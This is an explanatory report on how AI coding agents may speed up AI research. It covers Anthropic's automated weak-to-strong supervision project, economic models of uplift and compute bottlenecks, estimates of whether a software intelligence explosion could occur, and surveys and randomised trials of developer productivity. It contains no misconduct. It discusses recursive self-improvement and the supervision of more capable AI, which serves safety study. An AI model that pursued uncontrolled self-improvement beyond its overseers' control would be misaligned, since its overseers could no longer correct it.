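All these experiments gave the agents a number to improve, but in a research laboratory someone first has to decide what to measure and which ideas deserve a large training run. Anthropic argues that this may matter less than it seems, because ideas as important as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, come years apart. Most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Prime Intellect's agents were good at that kind of work, but they relied on other people's ideas.

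In a project published in April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude agents more freedom to research whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This matters for safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents proposed hypotheses, designed and ran all the experiments, and shared their findings with each other.

The score was the share of a performance gap that a method recovered. The gap ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers, working for about a week, recovered roughly 23% of the gap, while the agents recovered 97%. If the gap ran from 60% to 80%, these results would correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%.

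The agents had more time, with a total of 800 hours of work compared with about 80 for two people in an ordinary week. Their computing cost roughly $18,000. People also chose the problem and the scoring method. Most importantly, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, the kind a company would want to supervise. A method that nearly closes the gap in a small experiment may depend on features of that experiment, much as some scaffolds improved only on the benchmark that guided the search.

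Anthropic also tested one part of research judgement, choosing what to do next. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had set off in an unhelpful direction, and asked Claude for a next step based only on the work up to that point. Another Claude, which was shown how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's step was better than the researcher's. It rated Opus 4.5's step better in 51% of cases and Mythos Preview's in 64%. With 129 cases, chance could shift each figure by about 8 points either way.

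The researcher had made a poor choice at each of these moments, which gave the models an advantage. Anthropic therefore repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next step had been strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Suppose a share q of a researcher's decisions resemble the first set and the rest resemble the second. The judge would then prefer the model in 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of all cases. This equals one half when q is about 0.68, so the judge would prefer the model in most cases only if researchers chose badly more than about two-thirds of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% in about five months suggests that newer models are better at spotting alternatives to a bad direction. But the judge compared only the suggestions, and nobody tried the model's alternatives.

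## How would faster coding turn into faster AI development?

Agents can speed up training code and find better recipes for small models, but these are single steps in a longer chain. A better assistant lets people write code faster. Faster coding lets them do more research, more research makes AI capabilities improve faster, and the next model is a better assistant. Each link depends on an assumption:

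| Link | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Better assistant to faster coding | People get more useful code per hour, even after checking it | Review takes up the time saved on writing |
| Faster coding to more research | Coding is a large part of the work, or can replace other parts | Researchers are still waiting for ideas, decisions or test results |
| More research to faster progress | Extra research finds improvements that work at full scale | Ideas get harder to find, or there are too few chips to test them |
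| Faster progress to a better assistant | New models are better at the work that holds research back | New models improve mainly at work that was already fast |

Economists describe such a link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) represents AI progress as a network of these links and multiplies the elasticities along each path, so one low elasticity reduces the effect of the whole path. Suppose a 1% better assistant makes coding 0.8% faster, 1% faster coding adds 0.5% to research, and 1% more research speeds up progress by 0.5%. The 1% better assistant then speeds up progress by 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2%.

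Uplift is how many times more a person or team produces with AI than they would without it. It is easy to confuse with acceleration, which is how many times faster AI capabilities improve than in an earlier period. Uplift measures the earlier part of the process by which faster coding could speed up AI development, and acceleration measures the result.

### From faster coding to more research

The calculation of how much a faster routine shortens a training run also works for a researcher's week. It is known as Amdahl's law, after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl. If coding takes up a share p of the work and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes S times as fast:

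S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours of a 40-hour week on coding, so p = 0.5, and AI makes coding 8 times as fast. Coding then takes 2.5 hours, and the whole week's work takes 22.5 hours. The researcher works about 1.8 times as fast overall (40/22.5). Even if coding took no time, the other 20 hours of work would remain, so the overall speedup can't exceed 2.

People change the mix of coding and other work when one of them becomes much faster, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that every piece of research needs them in fixed proportions. A researcher who used to think for a day about which of ten methods to try may now replace some of that thinking with coding, by having an agent program all ten and compare the results.

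Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When σ is 0, the proportions are fixed, as with bicycle frames and wheels. The higher σ is, the more easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If people divide their time so as to get the most research done, the uplift U is:

U = [p × s^(σ−1) + (1 − p)]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0, this is Amdahl's law. With σ = 1, the formula can't be used directly, but its limit is simply U = s^p. For coding that is 8 times as fast and originally took half the time, the results are:

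| σ | Share of time now spent coding | Code written | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 1.8 times as much | 1.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 8 times as much | 2.8 |
| 2 | 89% | 14 times as much | 4.5 |

The same gain in coding speed is therefore worth anywhere from 1.8 to 4.5, depending on a number nobody has measured for AI research. The amount of code written also varies widely, which makes it useful evidence.

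### What an eightfold rise in code implies

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026, each contributor merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. In a note published in July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR worked backwards from this figure to the uplift that could have produced it. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that AI doesn't help with anything else:

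| σ | Coding speed per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Research uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from row to row. If code can't easily replace other work, people spend less time coding as it gets faster, so only an enormous gain in speed could have produced 8 times as much code. That gain also frees a lot of time for other work. If code replaces other work easily, people spend nearly all their time coding, and a smaller gain in speed is enough. The uplift is this stable partly by luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when code output has risen about 7.4-fold.

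The table leaves out Amdahl's law (σ = 0) because it can't produce an eightfold rise in code. It assumes that code and the other half of the work stay in fixed proportion, so if the other half can at most double, so can the amount of code. Kwa also considers values of σ below 0.5 implausible, since they would mean that Anthropic's researchers now code more than 23 times as fast and spend less than 17% of their time coding.

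Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have probably given Anthropic's researchers an uplift of more than 2, with 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. The estimate depends heavily on the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI. Kwa chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people told him was reasonable, and he says a more thorough analysis should vary it. With σ = 1, the uplift is 8^p, which is 2 if researchers used to spend a third of their time coding and 1.5 if they spent a fifth.

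Kwa also examines what happens if AI speeds up routine code much more than important code. In one case, routine code took half the coding time before AI, and AI makes it 22.6 times as fast to write but important code only 2.8 times as fast. The uplift is then 2.49. Across the mixtures he finds plausible, it ranges from 2.33 to 2.66.

A bigger problem is that a line of code written by AI may be worth less than one written by a person. In a METR experiment from early 2025, ten developers did some tasks with AI and some without. Their code was an estimated 1.83 times as long when they could use AI, with a range of 1.2 to 2.6. If Anthropic's code is longer than it needs to be by the same factor, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold and the uplift to about 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than that, because output per person rose from 2.5 to 8 times the old level within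 two quarters, and he has heard that the newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones.

People also write programs with AI that they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks. Such programs add many lines of code but contribute little to research. People may also spend more time coding than is good for their research because it has become more fun, and the extra time would make the code look more valuable in the calculation than it is. And if the gains are mostly in work other than research, such as building products, research has gained less than the company-wide figure implies.

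Kwa stresses that the assumptions and conclusion are his own and that others at METR disagree. His colleague Nate Rush finds an uplift of 2 plausible for a single researcher, but thinks Kwa infers too much from one measure. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, the real rise is closer to 2.5-fold. Kwa's formula would then give an uplift of about 1.6. But if AI also makes non-coding work 1.3 times as fast, Kwa's estimate rises from 2.8 to 3.2.

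The calculation is most convincing as evidence that either much of the extra code has little research value or coding agents have made Anthropic's researchers roughly twice as productive or more. Only Anthropic has the data to tell which, because the answer depends on what the new code does and how people now divide their time.

### More researchers' work, the same chips

Doubling researchers' output doesn't necessarily double progress, because research also needs experiment compute, the computing power used to test ideas. Prime Intellect's agents needed about 14,000 chip-hours to improve the recipe for one very small model. At a large company, experiments use most of the research computing. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs.

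Kwa uses a rule suggested by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which the pace of research and development is proportional to:

(researchers' work)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45

With the same number of chips, an uplift of 2.83 makes research and development 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace would require an uplift of about 3.5.

This helps to reconcile Kwa's result with Anthropic's April 2026 safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, which said AI was "well short of" doubling the company's overall pace of progress. But 1.77 is still fairly close to 2. Kwa's uplift may be somewhat too high, or extra work from researchers may count for less than the rule implies. Timing could also explain part of the difference, since the report came out near the start of the quarter in which code output reached 8 times the old level.

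The rule also implies that more computing power speeds up research on its own. Kwa expects computing power to keep tripling every year, which would raise research input by a factor of 1.6 a year (3^0.45). He calculates that research and development would be 5.1 times as fast if computing power grew eightfold in two years and the uplift reached 3.5. However, that figure measures research input, and the resulting improvements may not grow as quickly.

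### Why a one-time uplift is not enough

Improvements tend to get harder to find as a field advances. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) cites evidence from a range of industries and products that research effort has risen while the results per unit of effort have fallen. In AI, the usual measure of results is software efficiency, and doubling it lets a developer reach the same capabilities with half the training compute.

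Cunningham and colleagues take both research effort and software efficiency to have roughly tripled each year. On these figures, the companies had to increase research effort ninefold every two years just to keep software improving at a steady rate. A fivefold rise over two years, like the one Kwa describes, would be slower, so it would not by itself imply that progress will speed up.

Suppose a company's research effort triples every year, and its software efficiency grows in proportion to all the research it has done. The company then gets an assistant that doubles everyone's research effort but never improves. Progress is twice as fast as before at first, 1.2 times as fast after a year, and 1.06 times as fast after two. The pace eventually returns to what it was, but the company stays about seven and a half months ahead of where it would have been.

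If ideas did not get harder to find, the pace would stay doubled but would not keep rising. A fixed uplift therefore speeds up progress once, and its effect may fade. Recursive self-improvement requires the uplift to grow as the models get better. In the terms of *From Grind to Grasp*, each new system has to make the next improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources.

### When do the gains compound?

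Suppose AI systems do all the research, on a fixed number of chips. Each time software efficiency doubles, the chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Whether progress speeds up depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. Let r be the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

If r is 1.4, doubling software efficiency requires multiplying the total effort by 2^(1/1.4), or 1.64. The next doubling then takes 1.64 times as much work as the last. But research is now twice as fast, so it takes 1.64/2 = 0.82 times as long. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much work and 1.35 times as long. In general, each doubling takes

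2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| r | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Total for five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 12 months | 9.8 | 8.1 | 6.6 | 5.4 | 42 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 60 months |
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16.2 | 21.7 | 29.3 | 39.4 | 119 months |

When r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. This is hyperbolic growth, and in theory r = 1.4 would produce infinitely many doublings within 67 months. When r is below 1, AI still improves AI, but each doubling takes longer than the last. The term "software intelligence explosion" usually refers to the case in which r is above 1 and progress speeds up without additional chips.

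The calculation is highly simplified. It treats r as constant, although the easiest improvements may come first. It also assumes that a thousand researchers achieve as much in a day as one researcher does in a thousand days, which can't be true in general because some experiments have to wait for the results of others. It represents better software only as more AI researchers, not smarter ones, although one much smarter researcher might achieve more than any number of copies of a less capable one. Finally, it assumes that AI researchers never run short of compute for experiments.

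People still do much of the work today, so doubling software efficiency doesn't double research effort. Suppose it multiplies effort by only 1.41, the square root of 2. Then r would have to be above 2 for the doublings to speed up, because easier discoveries would have to make up for the weaker feedback.

### How large is r?

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r in two ways for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. They first measured research effort by the number of published papers. The central estimates were above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, but the ranges also included values below 1.

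The other estimate uses OpenAI's staff and spending on computing after November 2022. In continuous growth rates, computing grew by 1.3 a year, staff by 0.85 and software efficiency by 1.1. The estimate gives computing two-thirds of the weight, based on its share of research spending, so research effort grew by about 0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year. That makes r about 1.1/1.15, or 0.96, which means each doubling takes about 3% longer than the last.

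But this r measures the return when staff and computing grow together. In a software intelligence explosion, the number of AI researchers would grow while the number of chips stayed the same. If researchers' work has one-third of the weight in research effort, doubling it counts for only a third of a doubling of that effort. Ho and Whitfill therefore divide their estimates of r by about three, which brings all of them below 1. The estimate of 0.96 becomes 0.32, and each doubling would then take more than four times as long as the last.

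| Estimate | r when all research inputs grow | r when computing is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, from papers | Central estimates above 1, range includes 1 | Below 1 |
| Ho and Whitfill, from OpenAI's growth | About 0.96 | About 0.32 |
| Cunningham and colleagues | About 1 | They estimate the effect of AI on research effort separately |

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, also found that r could be above 1. These estimates are not very independent, because they draw on much of the same data and Whitfill is an author of two of the studies.

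The data also have flaws that could bias the estimate of r in either direction. Counting only papers about language models misses useful ideas from computer vision, and counting only OpenAI's staff misses academic research. Ho and Whitfill think leaving out academic research may make r look too low, since research effort has probably grown more slowly at universities than at companies. For output, they have only an average rate of software progress, so they have to assume the rate was constant.

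A deeper difficulty is that staff and computing have grown at the same time, so their effects are hard to separate. Suppose staff doubles in a year, computing more than triples and software efficiency triples. These figures are consistent with researchers being responsible for all of the progress, in which case r would be about 1.6 (ln 3/ln 2) and multiplying AI researchers would set off an intelligence explosion. They are also consistent with computing being responsible for all of it, in which case extra researchers would add nothing.

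### Can more research work make up for missing chips?

Dividing r by three assumes that researchers' work can partly replace experiment compute, however lopsided the mix becomes. This is the σ = 1 case, applied to research work and compute instead of coding and other work. If σ is below 1 and compute is fixed, even an infinite number of AI researchers can speed up research only by a limited amount. Ho and Whitfill point out that progress then can't keep accelerating, however large r is.

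How soon the limit bites depends on σ. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that with σ of about 0.83, unlimited superintelligent AI would make software progress about 30 times as fast. The table extends this calculation to other values, giving work and chips equal weight:

| σ between work and chips | Research speed with 100 times the work | Research speed with unlimited work |
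|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 times | No limit |
| 0.83 | 6 times | 32 times |
| 0.67 | 3.3 times | 4 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

At 30 times the present pace, a year's progress would take about 12 days. A limit at that pace would rule out an endless explosion but not a very disruptive burst of progress. With a σ of 0.5, AI researchers could at most double the pace. Much of the dispute is therefore about where σ lies in a fairly narrow range. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch as saying that it knows of no good estimate of σ.

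One argument against a low σ is that the ratio of computing power to researchers has changed enormously over the years without either becoming a hard limit on progress, as one of them should have if σ were far below 1. This is less convincing if what matters is the number of experiments close in size to the largest models. Those models have grown along with the supply of chips, so a company with many more chips can't necessarily run many more such experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe the one attempt to estimate σ for AI research, by Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, as inconclusive.

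They also discuss evidence that many improvements in AI software pay off mainly in large training runs. If this is inherent to AI development, better ideas will be of limited use without more computing power for training. But researchers may have found such improvements because their companies kept building larger models and had little reason to look for other kinds. A company that couldn't get more chips, or an AI system told to improve itself using the chips it had, might look for methods that make better use of small runs.

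The experiments with training code give a little evidence on whether results from small experiments hold at larger scale. Karpathy's 20 or so changes still helped on a somewhat larger model, but the method that Anthropic's agents found for supervising a stronger model did not transfer cleanly to production scale. A company has to run more large experiments when the small ones are less reliable.

Ho and Whitfill propose settling such questions by experiment, for instance by giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper method, asking research managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both. Answers to hypothetical questions are weaker evidence than experimental results, but they could show whether managers think they are short of people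 or computing power.

### Is the present loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues combine the links into a single test. They ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of chips stopped growing, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if the product of three numbers is above 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained from better AI) × (capability gained from better software)

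They set r, the return to research, to 1 because research effort and software efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmark results into one score per model. From the relation between training compute and ECI scores, they estimate that each doubling of software efficiency adds about 4.5 points.

If r is 1, acceleration sustains itself if those 4.5 points also double research effort. Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15% more research effort per ECI point (about 17% if the gains compound from point to point). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so to meet that threshold, upgrading would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

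One estimate of how close the present loop comes to the threshold uses the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. At the start of that period, it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. In Anthropic's later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, staff reported a fourfold uplift. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. To reach the threshold, research effort would have had to rise almost twelvefold over the same 16 points.

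They conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. If the feedback stayed at 9% per point and the number of staff and chips stopped growing, each doubling of software efficiency would take about 1.35 times as long as the one before, as in the example with r = 0.7.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on people's own estimates of their uplift, which Cunningham and colleagues expect to be exaggerated. It also treats researchers' work as the only input. If that work gets Greenblatt's weight of 0.55, a fourfold uplift more than doubles research effort, which comes to about 5% per point.

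But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Suppose, for illustration, that the first 12 points raised the uplift from 1 to 1.5 and the last 4 raised it to 4. The average would still be 9% per point, but the last 4 points would have added 28% each, well above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think that recent improvements have helped research more than earlier ones. They cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally rose 100-fold in six months. That shows a large change in how OpenAI works, but not how much additional research resulted.

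The choice of r matters as much. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of yearly software progress ranging from 1.5-fold for small models to tenfold. If software efficiency rises tenfold each year while research effort triples, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to just under 8% per point. The 9% estimate would then pass the test, but the 5% estimate would not. If efficiency grows less than threefold a year, r is below 1 and the threshold rises above 15%.

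Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate how much better AI adds to research effort without relying on staff reports of their own productivity. It multiplies the share of the research budget spent on running AI researchers by the value of one capability point, measured in extra copies of the AI. In older data, one point is worth roughly 15 to 30% more copies. Even at the higher value, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to pass the 15% threshold, and at the lower value the whole budget would fall just short. No company publishes this share, but they think it is still low compared with spending on staff and experiments. This supports their conclusion, although the value per point comes from two separate studies of different tasks and generations of models.

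### Partial loops and outside money

The test treats capability as a single quantity, but AI may help with some parts of model development much more than others. Suppose training requires two processes that use equal amounts of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the other still uses as much computing as before, so total efficiency can at most double, which is another case of Amdahl's law. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then slows when the easy part is done. For example, a kernel that already runs at 50% of a chip's maximum speed can become only twice as fast.

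They found signs of this in METR's study of the contest that Prime Intellect's agents also entered. Agents quickly found cheap improvements, but beyond a few thousand dollars per run, more spending brought hardly any further gain. Human contestants' returns diminished much more slowly as spending rose. An assistant like that helps research along at first but doesn't sustain its progress.

AI could also become much better at improving AI without becoming much better at most other work, because training code is easy to test automatically, unlike a business strategy or a medical treatment. Cunningham and colleagues think progress is more likely to accelerate in such narrow, easily tested skills in the near term than across the board. The last link of the chain would then hold for coding and optimisation, but people outside AI companies might see little change in other fields.

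Failing the test doesn't mean that AI progress has to slow down, because staff and computing power are still growing. *From Grind to Grasp* points out that progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more work, if enough additional work goes in. Revenue from better AI can fund some of that growth by buying more chips for training and experiments, which lead to better AI. This loop can strengthen the research loop, but it is slower because chips and data centres take time to build. AI companies currently fund much of their spending with investors' money, so the loop's strength also depends on what investors expect.

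Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that there is almost no direct evidence on how much research effort rises with each additional point of capability. They would like to see a randomised trial of how much a more capable model adds to researchers' productivity. The available studies measure only how much more people produce with AI than without it, and even those results differ widely.

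## How much does coding assistance speed up the people who build AI?

Published estimates of how much AI helps programmers range from a 19% slowdown to a 17-fold rise in the number of lines they write. The range is wide partly because people measured different things, and partly because the tools changed a great deal between studies. AI companies mostly publish the share of their code that AI writes, the amount of code they produce, and their employees' estimates of how much AI helps. Randomised trials isolate the effect of the tools much better, but most of the participants don't build AI, and newer models have replaced the ones they used.

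### The share and the amount of code

Claude's share of the code merged at Anthropic rose from the low single digits, before the company launched Claude Code in February 2025, to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic considers the 2026 figure conservative because its records miss some of Claude's work and because ordinary programs generated some of the remaining code.

Claude's share of the code doesn't show how much faster engineers work. Suppose an engineer used to write 100 lines a day by hand. If Claude adds 400 lines to those 100, its share is 80% and output is five times as high. If Claude instead writes 80 of the 100 lines, its share is still 80% but output is unchanged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software company whose own labels attributed about 90% of pull requests to AI by April 2026. Its developers were then opening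 about twice as many pull requests each as in early 2025, a much smaller increase than the 90% share might suggest.

The amount of code does at least measure output. At Anthropic, the number of lines each engineer merged per day stayed level for four years, then rose eightfold. The company doesn't reward people for writing more lines, so they have little reason to pad their code. Even so, it calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, since the figure measures quantity rather than quality.

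The two Anthropic figures seem inconsistent. If output is 8 times the old level and Claude writes 80% of it, the other 20% is 1.6 times what an engineer used to merge. Engineers are unlikely to be writing more code by hand than before Claude Code existed, and one employee says they haven't written any in about five months. Most of the remainder is probably generated code or work by Claude that wasn't recorded as such.

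Code volume has also risen sharply outside AI companies. According to Anthropic, GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software projects, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, or about 14 billion a year. This rise doesn't show that the world now produces 14 times as much useful software, because commit counts don't measure usefulness. The same problem affects Kwa's conversion of Anthropic's eightfold rise into an uplift of about 2.5.

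### What Anthropic's employees report

A survey can estimate the speedup without counting lines of code. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees from its research teams to compare their output using Claude Mythos Preview with what they would have produced without any AI model, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much.

Anthropic considers a large gain plausible but expects the true gain was somewhat lower than respondents estimated. Many respondents may not have thought carefully about the question, and earlier research has shown that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. An earlier poll, about Claude Opus 4.6, had only 16 respondents, whose estimates ranged from 1.3 to 8 times. METR (2026) also criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its small sample, coarse answer options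 and framing, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall level of risk.

The most detailed criticism of the 4x poll came from an AI safety organisation, in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. It distinguishes several things that "4x" could mean:

- In serial labour acceleration, everyone at the company works four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking, but without AI.
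- In parallel labour acceleration, the company has four times as many people of the same ability, also without AI.
- In current work acceleration, last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI.

A team gains much more from working four times as fast than from having four times as many people. If an engineer needs eight days to find a fault because each test depends on the result of the last, working four times as fast cuts this to two days. Adding three colleagues might hardly shorten the search. Last week's work is also a poor comparison because people who have AI take on tasks that suit it, including some they would never have done by hand.

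Redwood Research then works out what a serial acceleration of 4 would do to AI progress, using the rule that Kwa took from Ryan Greenblatt. With a fixed number of chips, a serial acceleration of X makes research and development X^0.55 times as fast. The post assumes that two-thirds of AI progress comes from better algorithms and one-third from larger training runs, which faster employees don't affect. Progress therefore becomes (2/3) × X^0.55 + 1/3 times as fast:

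| Serial labour acceleration | Pace of AI research and development | Pace of AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1.55 (Redwood's guess) | 1.27 times | 1.18 times |
| 4 (the poll, read literally) | 2.14 times | 1.76 times |
| 5.3 | 2.5 times | 2 times |
| 40 | 7.6 times | 5.4 times |

If employees really worked 4 times as fast, AI progress should have sped up by about 75%, close to the doubling that Anthropic treats as a "dramatic acceleration" in its risk assessments. But Anthropic also said that doubling progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it was seeing, or about 40x. By Redwood's rule, which is only meant for gains below about 30x, 5.3x would be enough. Either Anthropic was using a very different model, which Redwood thinks it should publish, or the poll mostly captured general impressions that don't match any precise definition of uplift.

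Redwood's own guess of 1.55 is also a low-confidence estimate, according to the post, and it depends heavily on the exponent. A serial acceleration of 4 speeds up progress only 1.34 times if the exponent is 0.3 instead of 0.55, and 2.09 times if it is 0.7. Later evidence has made the low guess look less likely. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, but METR's November assessment of Anthropic put the acceleration at about 2. That assessment covers newer models, and METR does not attribute all of the acceleration to AI, so it doesn't confirm the 4x poll either.

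### Speed and value

METR tried to separate the meanings of uplift by surveying 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and PhD students. To measure speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. It also asked three questions about value, such as how many months they would have needed to deliver equally valuable work without AI, or how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

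The median answer was a 3x gain in speed but, depending on the question, a 1.4x to 2x gain in value. METR gives an example of how the two can differ. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the rest of the week. Doing the same work without AI would have taken 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 weeks, so the researcher can truthfully report a speed gain of almost 4x. But without AI, the researcher would have skipped the website, which adds only slightly to the value of the week's work.

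METR suspects that Anthropic's employees compared the tasks they now do with AI against the same tasks without it. The wording of the March poll should have discouraged this, since it referred to projects people would have worked on regardless. If they still answered about speed, and the ratio of speed to value at Anthropic is the same as in METR's survey, a median answer of 4x would correspond to a gain in value of about 1.9x to 2.7x.

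Value estimates can also be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had answered 10 or more to at least two of the value questions. It could examine public work by two of them and was confident both had overstated the gain. Only one of the seven clearly seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, and METR thought this person had gained more in quantity than in value. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group. They may be better calibrated because they know about earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps, but they may also give those findings too much weight or do work that suits AI less well.

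The respondents may also have had unusual views or habits, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part. The survey is more useful for showing how much the answer depends on the question than for estimating the uplift at an AI company. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value, and that they survey managers or people who study productivity as well as the employees who use the tools.

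### What randomised trials have found

Randomized trials assign AI access by chance, either to people or to tasks, and compare completion times, so they don't rely on people's guesses about what they would have done without AI. In one early trial, reported in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task in the summer of 2024. Engineers with three AI features finished in about 21% less time, though the margin of error was wide.

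A year later, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial by METR that used developers' real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks from open-source projects they already contributed to. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Because the developers listed the tasks before the assignment, AI could not change what counted as a task. When they could use AI, they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

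The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the developers had expected it to cut the time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. The developers had an average of five years' experience with their projects, which were large and had strict quality standards, so they may have had less to gain from AI than someone working on unfamiliar code.

METR began a follow-up in August 2025 with 10 of the same developers and 47 new ones, who between them worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published these results alongside the earlier one:

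| Group | Period | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original developers | Early 2025 | 19% more | 2% to 39% more |
| Returning developers | From August 2025 | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| New developers | From August 2025 | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

The 19% slowdown is out of date as an estimate of how AI affects programmers' speed now. The developers used models from before mid-2025, and only 44% of them had tried Cursor before the trial. Since then, agents that edit files and run tests on their own for hours have become common. The developers who were slower with AI in the first trial were probably faster with it in the second, although both of the newer confidence intervals include zero effect. The gap between developers' estimates of their speed and the measured results is harder to dismiss, because nobody has shown that people have become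 better at judging their own speed.

METR considers its newer estimates of the speedup unreliable, and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the most enthusiastic users never took part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it easier to decline. Between 30% and 50% of the participants chose not to submit some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said they avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

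Suppose a developer has eight tasks that each take 10 hours by hand and 9 with AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten from 120 hours to 76, a saving of 37%. If the developer submits only the eight ordinary tasks to the trial, the measured saving will be 10%.

Some developers also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was busy, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken. Another developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI, so METR couldn't compare that developer's times with and without it.

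*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to adjust for the missing people and tasks. It starts from an overall speed-up of 6% and reaches about 20% with assumptions that deliberately favour a large effect, still far below the gains employees report. But an adjustment can't recover tasks nobody submitted, and the data come from late 2025, before Claude Mythos Preview and the models that followed it.

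METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that more recent models speed developers up materially, but that this kind of trial can no longer measure by how much, because fewer people will agree to work without AI as it improves. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay and trials with the same fixed tasks for everyone. It could also assign each developer to work either with or without AI for the whole trial. This would stop developers from choosing tasks based on whether the coin flip allowed AI, but even more of them might refuse to take part.

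### From code to finished software

Studies of ordinary work cover far more people and newer tools, but they provide weaker evidence about cause and effect. A study by He and colleagues followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Among the 564 developers with enough data, average monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

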